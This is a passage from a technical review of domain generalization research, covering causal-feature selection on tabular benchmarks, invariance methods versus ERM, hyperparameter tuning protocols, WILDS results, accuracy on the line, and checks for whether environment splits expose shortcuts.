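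The researchers could have sorted some columns wrongly, so they repeated the tests with single features removed or added and with 500 random subsets per task. Almost no subset beat the full table. The exceptions were in the task of predicting whether a pupil answers the next question correctly, with schools as environments. Accuracy at new schools improved when the model was not given the skill that the question tested, although the skill is surely a cause of the answer. The researchers could not explain this.

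### Were the environments suitable?

The 16 tasks are a weaker test of states, years and institutions than their number suggests. Three use regions of the United States, two use schools or types of college, and none uses years. The other eleven divide people by a personal or medical characteristic, and several of these divisions look invalid by the rules for choosing a splitting variable:

| Label | Training environment | Test environment |
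| --- | --- | --- |
| Unemployment | High school diploma or higher | No diploma |
| High blood pressure | Underweight or normal weight | Overweight or obese |
| Public health insurance | No disability | Disability |
| Sepsis within six hours | Up to 47 hours in intensive care | More than 47 hours |

Some splitting variables are themselves causes of the label. Education probably affects unemployment directly, excess weight affects blood pressure, and a disability can make a person eligible for public insurance. Adding such a variable to the inputs would not fix the split, because its test values never occur in training.

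Regions can be invalid environments too. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues point out in *When Shift Happens* (2025) that American states have different rules about who may receive food stamps, so households with the same income and size can have different labels. Nastl and Hardt make a similar point about causes in general, using the example that smaller classes improved teaching results in Tennessee but had a much smaller effect in California. They argue that the assumptions behind the theory of causal invariance rarely hold in tables like these, but they don't claim to refute the theory.

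Nastl and Hardt offer a possible explanation for why models that use all features predict best. Suppose the same kinds of people live in every region, in different proportions, and each kind has the same chance of a high income everywhere. The best predictor for one region is then the best for all of them, and leaving out a column can only lose information. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), which supplied 14 of the tasks, fits this explanation. It concludes that better accuracy in the training environments is likely to raise accuracy in new ones.

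### The reply of August 2025

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, argue that the comparison did not test causal theory, because the features labelled causal were often unstable. They examined three tasks in which causal features had done especially badly, using Nastl and Hardt's published plots of "concept shift" for each feature. In the income task, place of birth and race had large shifts although both were labelled causal. In the public insurance task, the same was true of age and difficulties with sight or memory. Many non-causal features hardly shifted. A model using all the features could rely on these stable ones, so its success is to be expected.

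They support this with a simulation in which

$$y = a\,x + s\,\mathbf b^\top \mathbf r + \text{noise}$$

Here x is the causal feature, **r** contains the features they call non-causal, and s is 1 in training. If s is also 1 in the test, the model with all features wins. If s is −1, the model with x alone wins. We can work out where the advantage changes hands. Suppose the features are independent with mean 0, the noise has variance 1, and B is the variance of **b**ᵀ**r**. With unlimited training data, the mean squared errors are

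| Model | General s | s = 1 | s = −1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x only | 1 + s²B | 1 + B | 1 + B |
| All features | 1 + (1 − s)²B | 1 | 1 + 4B |

The model with all features is better whenever s is above ½, so an unstable relation can lose almost half its strength in the new environment and still be worth using.

The simulation is less useful as evidence about causes. Since **r** appears in the equation for y, it would normally count as a cause of y, with an effect that changes between environments. The simulation therefore compares a stable feature with unstable ones.

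The evidence from the plots is also uncertain. They use the Fréchet dataset distance, which, according to *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025), compares the distributions of a classifier's internal representations in the training and test data. This distance can be large just because the inputs differ. The test environment for income is New England, where people are far more likely than elsewhere to have been born in New England. Place of birth could therefore show a large "concept shift" even if its relation to income were the same everywhere. Comparing the share of high incomes for each birthplace in both environments would be a more direct check.

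Machlanski and colleagues' argument about hidden causes is stronger. The theory guarantees stability only for the complete set of direct causes, and no table contains all of them. Nastl and Hardt's causal features are a cautious selection from the recorded columns, so the theory doesn't guarantee that their relation to the label is stable. But analysts have the same incomplete tables, so it still matters to them that keeping only the known causes reduced accuracy in new environments on these 16 tasks. Neither group tested whether splitting the data by state or year would help a method remove a particular shortcut.

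### Using the environment instead of removing it

In one of Reddy and colleagues' simulations, y rises with x in every environment, but a hidden variable with a different average in each environment affects both x and y. A line fitted to the pooled data slopes downwards, and IRM, V-REx and group DRO also produced a downward slope. Giving the model summary statistics of x for each environment, such as its mean, corrected the slope, because these statistics indicate the level of the hidden variable. Adding a feature correlated with the hidden variable improved the predictions further.

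On this view, a non-causal column can be valuable because it stands in for a cause that nobody recorded, and differences between states should be modeled rather than erased. Modeling them requires information about the new state, at least the distribution of its inputs. It also brings back the problem of the two hospitals, where information about the environment raised average accuracy but harmed one group. Reddy and colleagues therefore restrict their argument to cases where the environment carries no sensitive information.

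Causal knowledge may also help without being used to delete columns. *CAFE* (2026) uses an approximate causal graph to guide the construction of new features from existing ones. On American census data, its models kept between 91.4% and 95.2% of their performance when moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. A rival method that builds features from correlations did worse than using the original columns in two of these three shifts. The result does not contradict Nastl and Hardt, because the models can still use non-causal columns. The study is also one of the few, along with the house-price experiment of Lin and colleagues, to test years as environments.

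### How large must the shift be?

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give exact conditions under which each side of this dispute is right, at least for linear models. Their example has two causes of Y and two effects, like the causes and symptoms of a disease:

- Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise
- X₃ = Y + noise
- X₄ = Y + noise

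All noise has variance 1. In the new environment, X₁, X₂ and X₃ each receive an extra shift of size t, while X₄ still depends on Y as before. The mean squared errors of models trained in the old environment are as follows:

| Features | Formula | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X₁ and X₂ (the causes) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₁, X₂ and X₄ | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
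| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 2.11 |

Using all features is best until t reaches √(3/2), or about 1.22. It does worse than using the causes alone only when the shift exceeds √6, or about 2.45, times the standard deviation of the noise. If states differ by less than that, we should expect Nastl and Hardt's result. The second row also shows why selecting only causes discards useful information, since it excludes X₄, a stable effect of the label.

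Knowing which row to use requires environments that reveal the shift in X₃. Suppose the two training environments differ only in X₁, while the test environment differs from them in three respects. Every set that contains X₁ then passes the invariance test, so invariant causal prediction returns X₁ alone, and that model's error grows without limit as t increases. IRM, V-REx and group DRO all give the same model as ERM.

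Kostin and colleagues therefore consider an analyst who also has a few labelled examples from the new environment. The analyst fits one model per candidate set of features on the old data and uses the new examples to reject the bad ones. Let M be the number of candidates and Δ the gap in error between the best candidate and the next. Up to constants, it is enough to have

$$n \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\log M}{\Delta}$$

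new examples, provided that the best candidate is nearly as good as any linear model could be in the new environment. The guarantee also requires plentiful old data, new inputs that do not lie too far from the old ones, and at least roughly as many new examples as there are features. Even with two candidates and unlimited old data, no method can reliably pick the better one with far fewer than 1/Δ examples.

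For the choice between all four features and the set with X₄, 1/Δ is 6 at t = 0, 18 at t = 1 and less than 1 at t = 4. Large shifts are therefore easy to detect, and near t = 1.22 the choice is difficult but makes little difference. Simulations with 4 and 8 new examples followed this pattern. The procedure did about as well as the model with all features at small shifts, and about as well as the best invariant model at large shifts. In between, 4 examples were too few to reject the bad candidates, and the error rose above that of the invariant model. With 8 examples, the error was much lower.

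Kostin and colleagues also tested the procedure on a light tunnel, a physical device with lamps, filters and sensors whose causal graph is known. They trained on three settings of the device and tested on a fourth, strongly shifted one. ERM had the largest error and invariant causal prediction had a smaller one, while the new procedure achieved a low error with few examples. In a version with camera images, ERM, IRM and group DRO learned almost the same predictor and all performed badly. They attribute this to the training environments being too similar for such a flexible representation.

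Gene activity data were harder still. The researchers chose ten genes, used one as the label, and treated experiments that each suppressed a single gene as environments. Many unrecorded genes influence these ten, and invariant causal prediction rejected every set of features. Because the environments hadn't narrowed the choice, the procedure had to start from all 512 possible sets.

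## Testing a choice of environments before deployment

The usual way to test a predictor is to hold back some labelled examples and measure its accuracy on them. These examples normally come from the same environments as the training data, so a shortcut that works in every training environment also works in the test. In Colored MNIST, for example, a predictor that uses colour scores higher on the held-out examples than one that uses shape, but it does badly in the third environment, where the link between colour and label is reversed.

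*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) separates the conditions a predictor must meet to work in every environment from those that guarantee it will. In the paper's model, where spurious features add no information once the causal features are known, the predictor must be the best possible one in each training environment, which an analyst can check with enough data. A guarantee requires a further condition, such as training environments that together contain every combination of causal and spurious features. For cow pictures, these would include cows on beaches, in snow and indoors. An analyst with only a few environments cannot tell whether any combination is missing.

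### Three ways to tune a method

The same blind spot affects training, because someone has to choose settings such as the penalty weight λ. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways of choosing them:

- *Held-out training data.* Set aside part of each training environment, pool these parts, and keep the settings with the highest accuracy on them. This assumes that the test environment resembles the training environments.
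- *One environment left out.* Train on all the training environments but one, measure accuracy on that one, and repeat for each. Then retrain on all of them with the settings that had the best average. This assumes that old and new environments are draws from one larger population of environments.
- *Test-distribution data.* Choose the settings by accuracy on labelled examples from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to compare methods, but it shows what better tuning could achieve. They allowed each method only 20 looks at such data.

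They applied all three to ERM and eight other methods on seven image data sets, training 45,900 networks in total. Each environment served as the test in turn. The table gives average test accuracy in percent:

| Tuning data | Colored MNIST, ERM | Colored MNIST, IRM | All seven sets, ERM | All seven sets, IRM | All seven sets, best method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out training data | 52.0 | 51.8 | 67.0 | 66.0 | 67.2 |
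| One environment left out | 34.2 | 36.3 | 63.8 | 62.9 | 64.7 |
| Test-distribution data | 58.5 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 69.2 | 69.4 |

No method beat ERM by more than one point on average, however it was tuned. IRM's small lead in the last row comes entirely from Colored MNIST. On the other six data sets, IRM was 1.8 points behind ERM, even with tuning on the test distribution.

The 52% for Colored MNIST is an average of very different results. When the reversed environment is among the training data, colour predicts the label correctly for only 45% or 50% of the pooled images, so ERM should learn the shape and score close to 75%. When the reversed environment is the test environment, ERM should learn the colour and score about 10%. The average of 75, 75 and 10 is 53, close to the 52% result.

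Leaving one training environment out for validation did worse, even though it seems closer to deployment. When the reversed environment is the test, colour is a useful predictor in both of the remaining environments, so leaving one out doesn't show whether a network relies on colour. When the reversed environment is in the training data, every network that learns colour from one training environment fails in the other, and the settings that score best are probably those that learn least.

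Tuning mattered just as much for the toxicity filters, where a split helped significantly only after Zheng and colleagues tuned the penalty on labelled GPT-3 texts.

### WILDS: environments that occur naturally

Most of those image data sets have artificial environments, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves doubted that anyone needs a cartoon classifier trained only on photographs. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten data sets with environments that occur in practice, and chose the splits with experts in each field. They kept only data sets on which ERM did clearly worse under the chosen shift.

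The table covers the two text data sets, one of computer code and two of images. The "Ordinary conditions" column gives ERM's average score for CivilComments and Amazon. For the other three data sets, it gives ERM's score on new examples from the training environments. The remaining columns give scores under the shift.

| Data set and environments | Score (%) | Ordinary conditions | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
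| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CivilComments, groups mentioned | Accuracy in the worst group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| Amazon reviews, reviewers | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | 71.9 | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Py150 code, repositories | Accuracy on method and class names | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |
| Camelyon17 tissue slides, hospitals | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
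| iWildCam photographs, cameras | F1, averaged over species | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |

The three methods clearly helped on only one of the ten datasets, CivilComments. Even there, Koh and colleagues attribute the gains of CORAL and IRM to the fact that they themselves had chosen to show the networks more examples from small groups.

WILDS tuned every method on environments used for neither training nor testing. This worked at least as well as tuning on held-out training data, whereas Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found the opposite. One likely reason is that WILDS has many similar environments, such as 323 cameras, while the earlier data sets have a few very different ones. An analyst with hundreds of cameras can therefore reasonably tune on cameras left out of training, but with three hospitals the result depends too much on which one is left out.

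### Where such comparisons stand in 2026

These results date from 2020, and the networks in them are now old. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent large comparison. It covers models that combine several kinds of input, such as video, sound and text, and includes 7,402 networks tuned on held-out training data. Dong and colleagues conclude that specialized methods offer only marginal gains over ERM, though their tables are a little more favorable to the specialized methods. The best method beat ERM by 8.3 points (78.2% against 69.9%) in diagnosing motor faults, by about 5 points on cooking videos with all inputs, and by 1 point in sentiment analysis. But choosing the best of eight methods after seeing the test results exaggerates the benefit, and the methods' ranking changed from task to task. MBCD, the best method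 on cooking videos with sound, scored below ERM on motors.

Many of these methods balance the different inputs and make little use of environments. JAT does use them, training the network so that its features do not reveal the environment. It gained 2.6 to 4.1 points on the cooking videos, 1 point on motors and half a point on sentiment.

Reddy and colleagues report that, on tabular data from new environments, an ordinary neural network was right 80.9% of the time, compared with 79.6% for group DRO and 65.5% for IRM.

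Higher scores on the older image benchmarks are also hard to interpret, because current networks start from weights trained on huge collections of web images. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) ask in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* whether the methods have improved or only the starting weights. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) warn in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* that web collections may already contain the supposedly unseen environments. If a network was pretrained on many sketches, for example, its accuracy on sketches does not measure how well it handles a new environment.

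### Benchmarks that cannot expose a shortcut

ERM's good results count against invariance methods only if relying on shortcuts lowers performance in the test environments. According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024), this happens when the non-causal correlations either reverse in the test environment or become sufficiently weak relative to the noise.

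Benchmarks that meet this condition lack a pattern called *accuracy on the line*, in which models with higher accuracy in the training environments also have higher accuracy in the new one. The pattern has a formal definition. For every model f under comparison,

$$\big|\,\mathrm{probit}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{train}}(f))-a\cdot\mathrm{probit}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}(f))\,\big|\le\varepsilon$$

Here the probit function stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and ε is a small tolerance. The two accuracies rise together if a is positive, but if it is negative, the models that do best in training do worst in the new environment.

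A simplified calculation shows how much a shortcut has to change before a benchmark can expose it. Suppose the feature to keep is right 75% of the time everywhere, while the shortcut is right with probability p in training and q in the new environment. If a model follows the shortcut on a random share s of the examples and the other feature on the rest, its accuracies are

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{train}}=0.75+s\,(p-0.75),\qquad \mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}=0.75+s\,(q-0.75)$$

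Suppose p is 0.85 and q is 0.80. The shortcut has become less reliable, but models that use it more still do better in both environments. Relying on the shortcut lowers accuracy only when q falls below 0.75, the reliability of the feature the model should keep, so a small change is not enough, though the shortcut does not have to reverse.

Colored MNIST passes when the reversed environment is the test, since q is then 0.10, but few other benchmarks do. In a longer paper, *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derived necessary and sufficient conditions and examined the leading data sets, most of which still showed accuracy on the line. The data sets came from WILDS and from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's DomainBed collection, according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025).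 For new benchmarks, the researchers suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change many correlations at once.

A correlation that still helps in new hospitals or at new cameras is arguably not a problem. According to *Domain Generalization: A Tale of Two ERMs* (2025), ERM is hard to beat because most benchmarks are image tasks in which a single classifier suits every environment. ERM's success on these benchmarks matters to someone who will use a predictor in similar places, but it is weak evidence of how the predictor will perform where the correlation no longer holds.

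An average can also hide such failures within one test environment. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained between 710 and 4,200 models per data set. They then searched each test set for a large subset on which models with higher training-environment accuracy did worse, and confirmed the result on models that had played no part in the search. The table shows the largest subset they found with a correlation of about −0.3 or below:

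| Test set | Examples | Largest such subset | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, photographs from a new collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita, a new camera | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
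| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

Over all the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86. Random subsets had strong positive correlations, as the full sets did, but the examples that models most often got wrong had correlations near zero.

These controls do not fully rule out wrong labels. If a label is wrong, a better model's predictions match it less often, which produces a negative correlation without any shortcut. That could explain the 250 sketches, but is unlikely to explain three quarters of the X-rays. The X-ray subset also contained more patients with certain pleural conditions, and models that improved overall did worse on these patients.

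### What the remaining checks can detect

Several checks can still reveal particular faults in a split before deployment:

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random environments as a control | Gains that do not come from the chosen split | Whether the split is valid |
| Adding data from the test environment to training | A test environment that is simply harder | Shortcuts that work in both |
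| Training under rival splits | Features that are kept or discarded depending on the split | Shortcuts that are stable under all the splits |
| Reversing a suspected shortcut | Reliance on that shortcut | Shortcuts nobody suspects |
| Asking domain experts | Effects of the label on the split, selection, changed definitions | Cues that people cannot perceive |

The diversity measure of Zhou and colleagues needs no invariance training, so it can be used beforehand to detect environments that barely differ. It cannot show that environments differ in the right respects.

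### Random environments as a control

As a control, the analyst replaces the chosen environments with random groups of the same sizes and leaves everything else unchanged. Any gain over ERM that remains is not due to the choice of environments. When Teney and colleagues grouped questions at random, they gained almost nothing, so their clusters explain the improvement. But in Peyrard and colleagues' control for language models, much of the benefit remained when the method ignored the environments.

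Researchers also use random splits to measure how much a shift reduces accuracy. When Koh and colleagues tested models that predict the properties of molecules, the score was 34.4 with a random split and 27.2 on molecules with new core structures. However, the two splits differ in their test examples as well as their training examples, and the examples in the shifted test set may just be harder. In the wheat-field images of WILDS, for example, densely planted wheat is harder to count wherever it grows.

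Where Koh and colleagues had enough data, they kept the test environments fixed and added some examples from them to the training data. On wheat from new places, this raised the score from 49.6 to 63.3, so the images were not too hard for the model. By contrast, in New York police records, training on the groups with the worst results did not help. The task was to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one, and accuracy still differed greatly between racial groups and places. They concluded that the records were noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing, a problem that no choice of environments would fix.

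### Rival splits

An analyst who is unsure whether to split by site or by year can train one predictor with each split. If the data is a table, the analyst can then compare which columns each predictor uses. Neural networks do not provide a list of the features they use, but the analyst can run both networks on the same examples and read the ones on which they disagree. In the invented example with two websites, these would be comments with grammar errors but no insult, and comments with the insult but no errors. The disagreement does not show which split is right, but it reduces the choice to a question about two features, which a person can answer.

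Agreement is harder to interpret. If every split leads to the same feature, that feature may be the right one or a shortcut that none of the splits exposes. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) shows how much depends on the available environments by adding a fourth one to Colored MNIST. When colour predicts the label correctly 70% of the time in the added environment, methods still do far worse in the reversed environment than in the others. When colour is right only 20% of the time there, this gap nearly disappears. This is because, with the reversed environment held out for testing, colour is right for 80% of the training images in the first case, more than shape, and for 63% in the second.

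Koh and colleagues split Amazon reviews by product category, date and reviewer, and Yelp reviews by date and reviewer. Many of these shifts reduced accuracy only modestly, so a predictor could pass such a test without facing a difficult shift. Even the large gap for Amazon reviewers in WILDS has little to do with reviewers being unfamiliar, since the score for the reviewer at the 10th percentile was similar whether or not the reviewers had appeared in training.

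Splitting the data by two variables at once can also expose failures that splitting by either one alone would miss. On satellite images of land use, accuracy differed between world regions only when the test images also came from later years, so a split by region within a single period would have missed the difference.

### Reversing a suspected shortcut

If the analyst can name a shortcut, the most direct check is to collect examples in which relying on it would lead to the wrong prediction. Stanford HAI describes a model that learned to recognize a collapsed lung from X-rays that often showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A suitable test set would include X-rays of collapsed lungs without a tube and of recovered lungs with a tube still in place. A model that relies on the appearance of the lungs should do about as well on these images as on others of similar difficulty.

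Dranker and colleagues used HANS, a ready-made dataset, in this way. When nobody can collect such examples, researchers can alter existing text examples instead, as Veitch and colleagues did by swapping words.

Exceptions are often rare, so the test is imprecise. With 100 examples and an accuracy near 70%, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points, so only a large drop would be detectable. The examples also stop being a valid test once someone uses them to choose λ. Pezeshki and colleagues' objection to validation data with group labels applies here too, since the analyst could use the same knowledge in training.

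The search for subsets by Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues can be done without naming a shortcut, but it needs hundreds of trained models and many labelled examples from a new environment. Someone must also interpret the result. The researchers asked AI models to describe what distinguished the selected images and got answers such as "extreme weather conditions" and "motion blur", but did not find the descriptions reliable.

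### Asking domain experts

None of these checks can establish that a split is valid, because validity depends on how the data arose. The people who produced the data often know how it arose. A doctor can explain whether patients reach a clinic because of their diagnosis, and a moderator can remember when the definition of toxicity changed. Koh and colleagues point out that clinical procedures and label definitions often change in medicine.

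Koh and colleagues' work on proteins that bind to DNA shows what such knowledge adds. They wanted to predict where a protein binds, using cell types as environments. Biologists know that these proteins form different complexes in different cells, so the same DNA sequence can bind a protein in one cell type and not in another. A split by cell type would therefore be invalid if the sequence were the only input, so the inputs also included a measurement of how accessible the DNA was in each cell. Still, they could not train a model that worked in all the cell types at once, even those in its training data, and they left the data set out of WILDS. They suspect that the inputs or the models were not rich enough. An analyst who sees the same failure should find out whether this is the cause before adding an invariance penalty, which can only remove information.

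Experts are less useful for finding shortcuts in images. Computers can identify a patient's race from a chest X-ray using features that nobody has yet been able to see, so a radiologist asked to list possible shortcuts would have had no reason to mention race.
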